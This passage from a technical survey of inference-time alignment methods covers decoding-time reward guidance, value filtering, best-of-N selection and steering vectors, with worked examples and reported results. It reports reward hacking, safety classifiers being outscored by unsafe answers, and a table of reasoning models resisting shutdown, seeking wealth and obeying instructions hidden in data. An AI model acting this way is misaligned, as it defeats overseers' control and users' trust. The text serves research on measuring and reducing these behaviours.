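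Their second training method, CD-Q, can learn from existing texts, including ones the base model did not write. The training target for an unfinished text is the average of the network's estimates for the possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. For "You are an" in the running example, the target would be 0.831. At the end of an answer, the target is the actual reward instead, and training gradually passes information about the reward back to earlier positions.

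Mudgal and colleagues report that a network trained for one base model also worked with another, and that operators can combine several rewards during generation. They limit their comparisons to KL divergences below 10 because larger divergences showed clear signs of overfitting, where text scores higher because of errors in the reward.

### Scoring unfinished text with an ordinary reward model

Training a value function takes effort, and many reward models already exist. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, use such a model to guide each token. In the form that Einbinder and colleagues describe, ARGS takes the most likely candidates and gives each the score

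score(v) = p(v) + w · V(v)

The method then picks the candidate with the highest score. V can be a value function or an ordinary reward model's score for the text so far. With w = 1, "expert" scores 1.54, "adult" 1.16, "apple" 0.93 and "idiot" 0.51, so the method picks "expert".

ARGS in this form adds the weighted value to a token's probability, so a low probability can lower the token's score by at most 1. With w = 2, a token with a probability of 0.0001 and a value of 0.95 beats one with a probability of 0.8 and a value of 0.5. An exponential tilt with λ = 2 would still make the second token more than 3,000 times as likely as the first. ARGS therefore needs the limit on the number of candidates to keep the text fluent.

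Developers normally train reward models on finished answers, so the score for half a sentence can be misleading. An answer that begins "Burglars usually get in through" may go on to recommend window locks or to explain how to force them. An ordinary reward model scores the fragment as if the answer stopped there, whereas a value function averages over the possible endings. An operator could instead have the model complete the answer after each candidate next token and score the results, but with 40 candidates and 200 tokens left, choosing one token would require generating 8,000 others.

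Khanov and colleagues report that ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, and that GPT-4 judged its answers better or equally good in 64.33% of cases. The rise in reward is weak evidence of better answers, because ARGS selects tokens for their reward.

Results were more mixed in an independent comparison by Lin and Zhang (2026), *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, which ran ARGS on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a recent reward model of the same size. Accuracy rose from 84.0% to 92.0% on school science questions and from 44.1% to 51.4% on MMLU-Pro, but a judge's helpfulness score rose only from 8.03 to 8.12. Choosing among 64 finished answers raised helpfulness to 8.67 but beat ARGS by only about a percentage point on each reasoning test. The reward model's errors on unfinished text are one plausible reason for the gap in helpfulness, since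 an open-ended answer can change direction many times before it ends.

Lin and Zhang also warn of reward hacking, in which a poor answer earns a high score. Their own method uses the reward model's gradients to insert a few tokens where the base model is uncertain. They found that these token-level signals could be noisy or inconsistent in meaning, and that sampling from them made the text unstable.

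### Reward models that score every next token

An autoregressive reward model avoids grading fragments as if they were finished. *GenARM* (2024) introduced this kind of model, which has the form of a language model. As *PARM* (2025) defines it, the reward of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities that the reward model gives to its tokens:

r(y) = Σ log p_r(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

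The reward model trains on pairs of finished answers, one of which people or another model preferred. The loss is low when the preferred answer has the higher total. If the totals, multiplied by a constant, are −20 for the preferred answer and −22 for the other, the reward model gives the recorded preference a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88%.

During generation, one pass through the reward model scores the whole vocabulary, and the new probabilities are

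new p(v) ∝ p(v) · p_r(v)^λ

The rule resembles DExperts without the anti-expert. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a model can in principle guide the base model to any distribution an ordinary reward model could produce under the KL-penalized objective. The proof does not show that training will find the right scores. Preference data fix only the difference between two responses' total scores, so a reward model can predict every preference correctly and still assign the credit to the wrong words.

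Chen and colleagues use the method to stop image-describing models from mentioning things that aren't there. For each training pair, they ask the model about several altered copies of an image and have it merge the answers. They treat the merged answer as better than the ordinary one, so they need no human labels. A reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on these pairs, then guided LLaVA-1.5 (7 or 13 billion parameters), and scores rose by 6.7% on POPE, a test for invented objects. Training the reward model took 0.4 hours, while methods that retrained the 7-billion-parameter model took 6.8 to 16.4 hours.

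An operator with several aims can train a separate reward model for each and combine their scores with chosen weights, as GenARM does. PARM instead uses a single reward model and combines parts of its parameters. *UniARM* (2026) continues the single-model approach.

Berdoz and colleagues score tokens without any extra training. Many developers fine-tune a model on example answers and then on preferences, with direct preference optimization. The logarithm of the ratio of a token's probability after the second stage to its probability before it shows how much the preference training favoured that token. Their method, alignment-aware decoding, always picks the token with the highest ratio, which counteracts the biases that the tilted distribution inherits from the base model.

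The ratio is unreliable for rare tokens because a tiny increase in a very small probability can make the ratio enormous. Berdoz and colleagues therefore exclude tokens that are much less likely than the top candidate. Across six datasets and four models, their method won 52% to 99% of comparisons with four alternatives, including ordinary decoding from the preference-trained model and choosing the better of two answers.

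### Filtering tokens by value

A tilt with a constant λ changes the probabilities at almost every step, even when every likely continuation is safe. Einbinder and colleagues designed value-filtered decoding to leave such answers alone. Their value function is a probe on the model's hidden states. They trained it on the answers to 5,000 prompts, 16 or 24 for each, with labels that said whether the finished answer was safe. (Other methods use a value function to edit the hidden states themselves.)

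To write each token, the program follows these steps:

1. Draw one token from the base model and estimate the value of the text with this token added.
2. Accept the token if the value is at least c, the threshold.
3. Otherwise, draw 39 more tokens and accept the first whose value reaches c.
4. If all 40 fail, use the one with the highest estimated value.

The accepted tokens follow the base model's distribution with the low-value tokens removed and the rest rescaled, as in the "Filter at 0.5" column. The program never has to calculate a value for every token in the vocabulary.

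A filter applies a condition to every token, while the tilt applies one to their average value. If the tilt only had to keep that average at or above 0.5, it would change nothing in the running example, because the base model already averages 0.831. The insult would keep its probability of 0.206, whereas the filter removes it.

The last step of the procedure is a fallback, which the filter would hardly ever need if the values were exact. The value of a text is the average of the values after each possible next token, so at least one next token always gives a value as high as the current one. After the first accepted token, a suitable candidate therefore always exists, though 40 random draws may miss it. In tests with various settings, the fallback rate stayed below 10% except at the loosest setting on one dataset, where it was about 70%.

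The same averaging explains why filtering improves safety. Removing the tokens valued below a threshold can only raise the average value of those that remain, and this holds at every step from the end of the answer back to the beginning. By the same reasoning, every partial answer has a chance of at least c of ending safely.

### How the false-intervention bound works

The filter makes a false intervention whenever the value of a safe answer dips below c along the way. If p is the base model's chance of answering a prompt safely, the proportion of safe answers affected is at most

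c/(1 − c) × the average of (1 − p)/p over safe answers

In their proof, Einbinder and colleagues calculate a ratio at each token: how likely the text so far would be among unsafe answers, divided by how likely it would be among safe ones. The ratio starts at 1. If the answer is safe, the ratio stays the same on average from one token to the next, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Because it also can't fall below zero, it has at most a 1 in 36 chance of ever reaching 36.

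The value falls below c exactly when the ratio exceeds (1 − c)/c × p/(1 − p). With c = 0.2 and p = 0.9, that limit is 4 × 9 = 36, so the filter changes at most 2.8% of the safe answers. With p = 0.5, the limit is 4, so the filter changes at most 25% of them.

A few risky prompts can dominate the average. Suppose 90% of safe answers come from prompts with p = 0.95 and 10% from prompts with p = 0.2. The bound for c = 0.2 is then 11.2%, compared with 1.3% if every prompt had p = 0.95.

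A low threshold protects the base model's answers but guarantees little safety. Setting c = 0.2 limits false interventions to 2.8% but guarantees only a 20% chance of a safe ending. Exact values would do better than this guarantee. A finished answer has a value of either 0 or 1, so any positive threshold would block the token that completes an unsafe answer. But both theorems assume the true value function, and a learned estimate does not separate safe from unsafe answers that cleanly, even at the end.

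Conformal calibration on held-out safe answers restores the limit on false interventions. The operator records the lowest estimated value in each answer, then chooses the highest threshold that would trigger an intervention in at most a share α of them, with a small correction for sample size. With 860 safe answers and α = 5%, at most 42 answers may have a lowest value below the threshold.

The limit holds however poor the estimator is, because a poor estimator leads to a lower threshold. But calibration does not restore the safety floor or the guaranteed improvement in safety. The limit is also an average over all safe answers, so the changes could still be concentrated in one subject, such as medical questions.

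### What the filter achieved in tests

Einbinder and colleagues compared their filter with controlled decoding (the exponential tilt) on three collections of prompts. They also added random noise to the estimated values, with a standard deviation up to twice their usual variation within an answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge considered harmless.

| Prompts | Base model | Filter | Filter with noise | Tilt | Tilt with noise |
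|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84 | 93.5 | 92.5–94.5 | 90.5 | 88.0–91.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76 | 93.5 | 85.0–92.0 | 79.5 | 79.5–83.0 |
| BeaverTails | 86 | 92.5 | 89.0–91.5 | 88.5 | 87.0–90.5 |

The filter led in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and noise level. The standard errors were about two to three points, so only its lead on PKU-SafeRLHF is large compared with the uncertainty.

The settings also favoured the filter. It was allowed to change up to 45%, 85% and 65% of the safe answers on the three datasets, in the table's order. The tilt used λ = 0.2, the weakest setting in the study, which in the running example would lower the probability of "idiot" only from 0.206 to 0.185. Einbinder and colleagues chose these settings to match the two methods' average constraint on the value, as one of their theorems requires. The table therefore does not show what a stronger tilt could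 achieve.

In theory, the filter should tolerate errors better, because an error matters only when it pushes a value across the threshold. Suppose the estimate is 0.05 too low for "expert" and 0.05 too high for the other words. With λ = 5, the tilt would give "expert" a probability of 0.626 instead of 0.734, while the output of a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would not change. The noise tests are a weak check of this advantage because they use a tilt with λ = 0.2, which amplifies errors very little.

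The results for different values of α show the price of safety more clearly. These are for HH-RLHF.

| Allowed false interventions | Harmless | Helpful | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% |

At the strictest limit, 5%, the filter changed about 17% of all answers but did not improve on the base model's 84%. At most about 4% of all answers were safe ones that it changed, so it must have changed most of the unsafe answers. The new text was evidently still unsafe in most cases. With a threshold low enough to spare 95% of the safe answers, the filter also accepts replacements that are only slightly better than the original.

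The filter can also make a safe answer unsafe. In one published example, the base model refused to discuss a homemade weapon. The filtered answer opened with the same words, but after the filter replaced one token, it began to describe the weapon. Einbinder and colleagues list two more such cases.

Even so, the filter has the advantage of leaving some answers unchanged, while the other decoding methods in the study changed every answer. A steering vector applied at constant strength also alters the probabilities in every answer. At a given level of safety, the filter was about as helpful as the other methods, and it had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF.

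Some of the loss in helpfulness comes from the scoring method. The judge had instructions to count a refusal as unhelpful and compliance with a harmful request as helpful, so a safer model will usually score lower.

A more serious weakness is that the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labeled the training data and judged whether answers were safe. The filter learned to predict this model's labels, so any harmful answer that the model mislabeled as safe would count as a success. The researchers agreed with the model on 256 of 280 balanced examples, or 91.4%, after refining its instructions to improve agreement. The disagreement rate of nearly 9% is larger than the share of harmful answers that remained under the filter in the comparison with the tilt.

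The probe was about as accurate on HH-RLHF in the first quarter of an answer (93.1%) as in the last quarter (93.4%). With a cut-off of 0.5, however, it missed many unsafe answers even near the end.

| Prompts | Unsafe answers detected, first quarter | Unsafe answers detected, last quarter | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 70% | 69% | 0.13–0.16 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 78% | 76% | 0.17–0.18 |
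| BeaverTails | 53% | 59% | 0.16–0.20 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted chance of a safe ending and the actual frequency of safe endings. With gaps this large, a threshold of 0.5 does not correspond to a 50% chance of a safe ending.

High accuracy in the first quarter may partly reflect the prompts, because a probe can score well by separating dangerous questions from harmless ones. A filter also has to rank the possible next tokens for the same question, which these figures do not measure. In the noise test on HH-RLHF, harmlessness stayed above 92% even when the noise was twice as large as the variation within an answer, so precise distinctions between tokens may have contributed little to the improvement.

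## Sampling several continuations and keeping the best

Best-of-N sampling draws N complete answers from the base model, scores each one, and returns the answer with the highest score. This avoids the problem of scoring unfinished text and requires only the texts and their scores.

### How far best-of-N moves from the base model

Let u be the probability that an answer drawn from the base model scores below a given answer. If one of the N draws produces the given answer, it is kept when the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Since any of the N draws could produce it, best-of-N makes the answer N · u^(N−1) times as likely as under the base model. With N = 8, an answer near the top becomes almost eight times as likely, and the median answer becomes one-sixteenth as likely.

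The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers. The average of ln u among winners is −1/N, so the divergence is

ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 8, the formula gives 1.20. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though researchers had long treated it as exact. The derivation assumes that the same answer never comes up twice. If a model has only two possible answers, each with a probability of 0.5, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, however large N is. For long answers, which rarely repeat, the formula is close to exact.

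Beirami and colleagues also show that, judged by the same score, the selected answer beats a fresh answer from the base model at most N/(N + 1) of the time. The fresh answer is as likely as each of the N sampled answers to score highest, so it has a 1/(N + 1) chance of doing so.

| N | Upper bound on KL divergence | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% |
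| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 512 | 5.24 | 99.8% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few samples. The bound on divergence holds for answers of any length, whereas changing every token's probabilities adds to the divergence at every step. A change that adds 0.1 per token reaches 1.20 after 12 tokens.

### The limit set by the base model

Best-of-N can return only what the base model writes. If each of eight independent samples for a prompt has a 30% chance of being bad, the probability that all eight are bad is 0.3⁸, or about 0.007%. If the chance is 95%, all eight are bad 66% of the time. At 99%, getting at least one good answer with 90% probability takes 230 samples, and the good answer must still score highest to be returned.

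These figures apply to a single prompt, and an average over many prompts can be misleading. If a model produces 30% bad answers because it always fails on 30% of prompts, selection leaves the failure rate at 30%.

Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, drew ten answers to each prompt from four reasoning models and checked them for behaviours such as flattery or compliance with harmful requests. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced some answers that showed the behaviour and some that didn't. On the remaining prompts, either all ten answers showed the behaviour or none did, so choosing among them could not have changed it. A steering vector changes the probabilities of different answers, so it can in principle produce answers that the unsteered model almost never gives.

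### Why a larger N can make answers worse

A reward model's score reflects both the true quality of an answer and the reward model's errors, so choosing the highest-scoring answer selects for errors that raise the score as well as for quality. Suppose 99% of a model's answers are ordinary, with true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model ranks them correctly. The other 1% are worthless, but a flaw in the reward model gives them the highest scores.

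| N | Chance of returning a worthless answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 7.7% | 0.82 |
| 64 | 47.4% | 0.52 |
| 512 | 99.4% | 0.01 |

Quality peaks at about N = 9 continuations and then collapses, but the average score keeps rising, so an operator who watches only the score would miss the collapse.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured this rise and fall with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OASST, a publicly available reward model. Their explanation is that as N grows, the winning answer is more often unlike the texts the reward model learned from, and its high score may depend on formatting or other surface patterns.

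Their remedy lowers the score of unusual answers. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal states on ordinary answers from the base model. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar text, so they subtract a multiple of the network's error from the reward. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
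|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% / 71.5% | 82.6% / 81.1% | 81.3% / 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% / 8.5% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 13.6% / 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% / 1.7% | 18.5% / 11.0% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the loss on GSM8K. But on the other two tests, the program did best when it ignored the reward and chose the most typical answer. The reward model evidently contributed little there, so the results may reflect its weakness more than how useful the penalty would be with a good reward model.

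Choosing the highest-scoring sample can still return unsafe answers when a safety filter runs first. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a program that samples N answers, discards those a safety classifier rejects, and returns the highest-scoring of the rest. If the few unsafe answers that pass the filter are more likely than safe ones to get extremely high scores, the chance of returning one approaches 100% as N grows, even if the filter rarely errs. For example, if 1% of all samples are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, the program returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time with N = 100.

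The researchers tested this on 714 harmful requests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using Llama Guard 3 as the filter and a second classifier to judge which answers were unsafe. With the reward model Beaver, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With the same candidates and filter but a different reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%. In 1.6% of cases at N = 256, every answer that passed the filter was unsafe. In a further 11.7% with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, a safe answer had also passed, but an unsafe one scored higher. The safety of the whole program therefore depends on the reward model as well as the filter, and an operator has to test the two together at the intended N.

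Despite these failures, best-of-N can still work well at moderate N. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that it achieves the best possible win rate if N is well chosen and the reward model usually ranks pairs of typical answers correctly. Earlier theory had found best-of-N suboptimal, but it measured average true reward, which is hard to define when people only compare answers. Sriraman and Block also describe a variant that penalizes making answers much more likely than they are under the base model, and its guaranteed performance does not decline as N grows. With ordinary best-of-N, the operator has to find the right N using human judgments or some other measure that was not used to select the answers.

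### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N draws one of the N answers at random, favouring those with higher rewards. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives each answer a weight of exp(λr), where r is its reward. With λ = 5, four answers with rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 have selection probabilities of 0.56, 0.34, 0.08 and 0.02. Ordinary best-of-N would always return the first, even though the 0.1 gap between the top two may be due to reward model error. Setting λ to 0 restores the base model, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N.

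As N grows, the results approach the tilted distribution, which has the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. For rewards between 0 and 1, the remaining divergence is at most sinh²(λ/2)/N. With λ = 2 and eight samples, this bound is 0.17. With λ = 5, lowering it to 0.1 takes 366 samples, so strong selection needs many samples for the bound to be useful. Soft selection with a fixed λ also avoids optimizing ever more strongly as N grows, but the tilted distribution still favours any answer that the reward model scores too highly.

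### Selecting one segment at a time

Choosing among whole answers throws away the good parts of the rejected ones. Suppose an answer has five independent parts, and the model gets each one right half the time. If the program samples eight whole answers, there is only a 22% chance that at least one is entirely right. If it instead writes eight versions of each part and keeps a correct one, it gets all five right 98% of the time while generating the same amount of text. The true advantage is smaller because real sentences depend on one another. This method also needs a score that works on unfinished answers.

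Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, address that difficulty by choosing where to pause. Language models tend to be confident within a phrase and uncertain about how the next one begins. Their method, CARDS, therefore ends a segment when the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, exceeds a threshold. It also enforces a maximum length, such as 32 tokens. The program then follows these steps:

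1. Write one segment with the base model.
2. Score the whole answer so far with an ordinary reward model.
3. Accept the segment if the score r reaches a target τ. Otherwise, accept it with a probability of exp(λ(r − τ)).
4. If the segment fails, discard it and write another from the same point.

With λ = 10, a score 0.1 below the target gives a 37% chance of acceptance, and a score 0.3 below gives 5%. The target rises as the answer gets longer, because longer texts tend to score higher. The method is a form of rejection sampling. The exact version would set the target τ to the highest possible reward and reproduce the tilted distribution for each segment, but it would reject far more text, so CARDS uses a lower target to save time.

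In tests on LLaMA-7B, the reward model scored these segments more accurately than fixed-length segments, and their scores correlated more closely with the score of the finished answer. Li and colleagues report that CARDS takes about 70% less decoding time than earlier decoding-time methods. It discards short segments instead of whole answers and does not need to score every candidate token. However, it cannot return to a segment it has accepted, so it keeps an opening that scores well but leads to a poor answer.

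### Choosing sentences by the behaviour they lead to

In Future Probe Controlled Generation (FPCG), Kortukov and colleagues select whole sentences using a forecast from the model's hidden states. To measure where an answer was heading, they stopped it after each sentence and had the model finish it 10 or 30 times. They used the share of endings with a given behaviour to estimate the probability of that behaviour at that point, though each estimate is rough because there were so few endings. In one example, a model complied with a harmful request in 70% of endings when its reasoning began with "Okay, so I need to", but in 40% when it began with "Alright, so I need to".

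This resampling is too slow for everyday use, so the researchers trained probes to predict the measured probabilities from the hidden state at the end of each sentence. The probes correctly identified whether a behaviour was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases, and in more than 70% of cases for 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. Their estimates of the exact probabilities were less accurate, typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points on free-form answers and 20 to 30 on multiple-choice questions. Such a probe is a value function in which the reward is 1 if the behaviour appears.

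Kortukov and colleagues distinguish features that detect a behaviour in existing text from features that predict it in future text. They trained a second set of probes only on final answers, where the behaviour had already appeared. Early in the reasoning, these probes predicted the outcome much less accurately than the first set, but the gap closed towards the end. Difference-of-means vectors usually come from finished answers too, so they probably capture detection features. The experiment shows that probes trained on finished answers are poor at prediction, but it is weaker evidence that the model stores the two kinds of information separately, because the second set was not trained on hidden states from the middle of the reasoning.

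FPCG generates ten candidate sentences, runs each through the model, and scores the resulting hidden state with a slightly larger probe. It keeps the sentence with the highest or lowest forecast, depending on the aim, and repeats this until the answer ends. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred without control and when FPCG selected against it.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-20b | QwQ-32B |
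|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring a small immediate reward | 46% → 5% | 26% → 4% | 24% → 10% | 18% → 3% |
| Seeking wealth | 43% → 15% | 13% → 5% | 8% → 6% | 13% → 4% |
| Resisting shutdown | 47% → 23% | 50% → 33% | 52% → 35% | 41% → 20% |
| Complying with harmful requests | 70% → 29% | 48% → 36% | 16% → 3% | 52% → 32% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 62% → 28% | 79% → 73% | 85% → 58% | 86% → 78% |
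| Siding with a user who is in the wrong | 70% → 14% | 70% → 33% | 59% → 43% | 66% → 40% |

The frequency fell in every case, but Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B still obeyed most of the hidden instructions. Forecasting can't help select a better sentence when every candidate leads to the same behaviour. On the two models tested with fewer candidates, even two candidates per sentence produced a clear change.

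### The comparison with activation steering

Kortukov and colleagues compared FPCG with difference-of-means steering on the same prompts. They built each vector from final answers and searched over two or three layers per model. For each behaviour, they used the strongest setting that caused less than an additional 10% of answers to break the required format.

On the DeepSeek model, FPCG had a stronger effect than steering on three behaviours, about the same effect on one, and a slightly weaker effect on two, although an appendix to the same paper reports an advantage on all six. Across 12 scenarios (six behaviours, each in both directions), steering raised perplexity in nine and FPCG raised it in one. FPCG also did better on Qwen3-14B, except on resistance to shutdown.

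Steering and FPCG differed more on the other two models. On gpt-oss-20b, steering was stronger for three of the six behaviours. For the other three (compliance with harmful requests, obedience to hidden instructions, and wealth seeking), steering ruined almost every answer, while FPCG still worked. On QwQ-32B, steering was usually stronger but failed completely on resistance to shutdown, which FPCG reduced.

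The 10% cap strongly affects these results because it excludes the settings at which steering changes behaviour most. The comparison therefore measures how much control each method offers at a tolerable level of damage. That is a sensible comparison for an operator, but a looser cap would favour steering. The cap also did not restrict FPCG, which made 15% of answers unusable in one DeepSeek scenario and 18% in one gpt-oss-20b scenario.

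The finding that steering failed on gpt-oss-20b also applies only to the strengths tested. The researchers scaled each vector to the length of the average hidden state and tried multipliers in steps of 0.5, so the weakest steering added a vector half as long as the average hidden state at every generated token. If that setting broke the text, the test could not show whether a multiplier of 0.1 would have worked.

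The design of the comparison also favours selection on perplexity. FPCG returns sentences that the unmodified model wrote, which rarely have high perplexity, while steering ran at the strongest setting the cap allowed. The methods also differ in two ways: FPCG uses prediction features to select text, while the steering vectors use detection features to alter hidden states. Testing a steering vector built from prediction features would show how much of FPCG's advantage comes from the better forecast.

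### Drafting with a smaller model

Ten candidates per sentence mean roughly ten times as much generated text. In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) reduce the cost of this kind of selection by having a small model write most of the candidates. For each step of a solution, the small model drafts N versions. The large model then calculates how likely it would have been to write each one, which takes a single parallel pass instead of token-by-token generation. The program adjusts the reward of each draft:

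adjusted reward = r + (1/λ) · ln(p_large / p_small)

The second term corrects for the drafts coming from a different model by lowering the score of those that the large model would rarely generate. At the researchers' setting of λ = 20, a draft that is 55 times less likely under the large model than under the model that drafted it loses 0.2 points. The program picks a draft by soft best-of-N and keeps it if its adjusted reward is at least 0.5. Otherwise, the large model generates N new versions of the step, and the program chooses among those.

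Geuter and colleagues prove that the distribution of the selected drafts approaches the large model's tilted distribution as N grows, provided the small model can generate every output the large model can. At λ = 20 and with rewards of up to 1, the theorem guarantees a KL divergence of 1 only with more than 10¹⁷ samples. It offers no guarantee at the N of 4 or 16 used in the timing tests, so the case for the method depends on its measured results.

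When a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model drafted for a 14-billion-parameter one, the program accepted about 90% of the drafts. At N = 4, it took roughly 15 seconds per problem, 28% less than the 21 seconds soft best-of-N took on the large model alone. At N = 16, it completed 51% more steps per second, with a relative loss in accuracy of 3%. A pair of Qwen2.5-Math models saved less time, about 17% to 22%.

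The program uses less compute than running the large model N times, but much more than generating a single answer with it. It also needs three models in memory, and the 7-billion-parameter reward model accounts for much of its running time. The program sometimes rejects a correct step because the large model would have worded it differently. Geuter and colleagues tested only mathematics and science questions, where a solution divides naturally into steps and a reward model can check each one. These conditions hold less clearly for tone or safety.

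## When a steering vector is only a word bias

Activation steering and a fixed logit bias coincide at the last hidden state. Adding a vector u there changes the logits to

W(h + u) + b = (Wh + b) + Wu = z + Wu

Wu holds one number for each token and doesn't depend on h, so the vector acts as a fixed logit bias.

Suppose that hidden states in the running example hold only two numbers, that h is (2, 1) after "You are an", and that u is (0, −1).

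| Next token | Row of W | Logit | Change from u | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expert | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.560 | 0.440 |
| adult | (1, −1) | 1 | +1 | 0.206 | 0.440 |
| idiot | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0.206 | 0.060 |
| apple | (0, −1) | −1 | +1 | 0.028 | 0.060 |

An operator could get the same probabilities without access to the hidden states by adding the four numbers in the "Change from u" column to the logits.

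### Where the equivalence stops

Adding a vector at the last hidden state always amounts to a logit bias, but most logit biases can't be produced this way. In the example, no vector can make "idiot" less likely and keep the other three words in the same proportions. Those three logits would have to change by the same amount, and with these rows only the zero vector does that. In GPT-2-small, Wu has 50,257 entries but can vary in at most 768 independent directions, one for each number in the hidden state.

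For the same reason, steering vectors usually can't produce the tilted distribution, which has the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, point out that this is true even with a separate vector for each position in the answer. The vector for the 40th token is the same whatever the first 39 tokens were, but the tilted distribution needs a change that depends on them.

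The equation also assumes that the vector enters after the final rescaling. Many current models divide the last hidden state by its root mean square, s(h), before they apply W. If the vector enters just before this step, and W absorbs any learned weights, the new logits (without b) are

W(h + u) / s(h + u) = [s(h) / s(h + u)] · z + Wu / s(h + u)

The first term rescales the model's own logits, like a change in temperature. The second is still a word bias that favours the same words every time, but its size depends on the context. A short vector shifts the logits about five times as far when s(h) is 2 as when it is 10.

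A vector added at an earlier layer also passes through nonlinear attention and feed-forward layers, so it can make one set of words more likely in one sentence and a different set more likely in another. Researchers cannot work out from the algebra how much of its effect is a fixed bias, so they have to measure it.

### A repair that only changed the label

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) examined a steering vector that seemed to correct a reasoning failure. Each of their questions pairs a premise with a second statement, and the model has to decide whether the premise entails or contradicts that statement. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", and "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice".

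Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got nearly all the entailment questions right and none of the 4,957 contradictions. Some of the contradictions are debatable. In the benchmark, if Alice is next to Bob and Bob is next to Charlie, Alice cannot be next to Charlie, but three people at a small round table would all be next to one another.

The researchers built a difference-of-means vector at layer 13 of 16 from two groups of hidden states. One group came from 100 contradiction questions that the model answered correctly with examples in the prompt, and the other from 100 that it got wrong. When a gate applied the vector only to the question types the model had failed, accuracy on those questions rose to 100% and no other answers changed. But the correct answer to every question of these types is "contradiction", so the gate supplied the information that the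 model lacked.

Yuan and Vlachos then removed the gate and applied the vector to 500 entailment questions of the types the model already handled well, a check they call cross-rule transfer. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, whereas a vector that had improved the model's reasoning should have done little harm. The model answered "contradiction" to 298 questions, up from 2. The 202 answers that stayed correct are compatible with a fixed bias, which reverses an answer only if the model's preference for it was weaker than the bias.

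A plain logit bias had the same effect as the steering vector. It raised or lowered the label tokens' logits by 3, a value chosen to match the shift that the vector caused. Both methods corrected all the contradictions when gated. Without a gate, they also scored the same as each other on three other reasoning tests of 100 questions each.

| Test | No change | Steering vector | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
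| CLUTRR (family relations) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SpartQA (positions of objects) | 71% | 29% | 29% |
| ProntoQA (chains of deduction) | 54% | 46% | 46% |

Identical scores are weaker evidence than they look, because any intervention strong enough to force a single answer would have produced them. In these tests, the unmodified model answered "entailment" to every question, and the steered model answered "contradiction" to every one.

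A pilot experiment on where the vector acts is more convincing. The model writes out its reasoning before the label. Steering only the label token gave 100% recovery, while steering only the reasoning tokens gave none. If the vector helped the model notice contradictions, steering the reasoning tokens should have produced some recovery.

### How far the result extends

The decisive result comes from one billion-parameter model, one late layer, and a vector that was almost certain to encode the label. All the correct examples ended in "contradiction" and all the wrong ones in "entailment", so the difference between correct and wrong examples was also a difference between two words. The same problem can arise whenever a model gives the same answer in all its errors. It is less likely for a property such as sentiment or readability, which no single word expresses.

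Extracting the direction with principal component analysis instead did not avoid the problem, and accuracy on the entailment questions still fell to 44.2%. The collapse also occurred on MNLI, a collection of less artificial sentence pairs, where a vector built from the model's failures lowered accuracy from at least 95% to 35.4% on questions the model had handled well.

The evidence on steering strength is less clear because Yuan and Vlachos's results contradict their text. In their table and appendix, strengths from 0.25 to 1 correct all the failures, and harm appears only from 1.5, the strength used in the audit. But they write that strengths up to 0.5 are too weak to correct the failures and that no intermediate strength corrects them without harm. They also don't report the angle between the vector and the label rows of W, which would have tested the diagnosis directly, but list this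 as future work.

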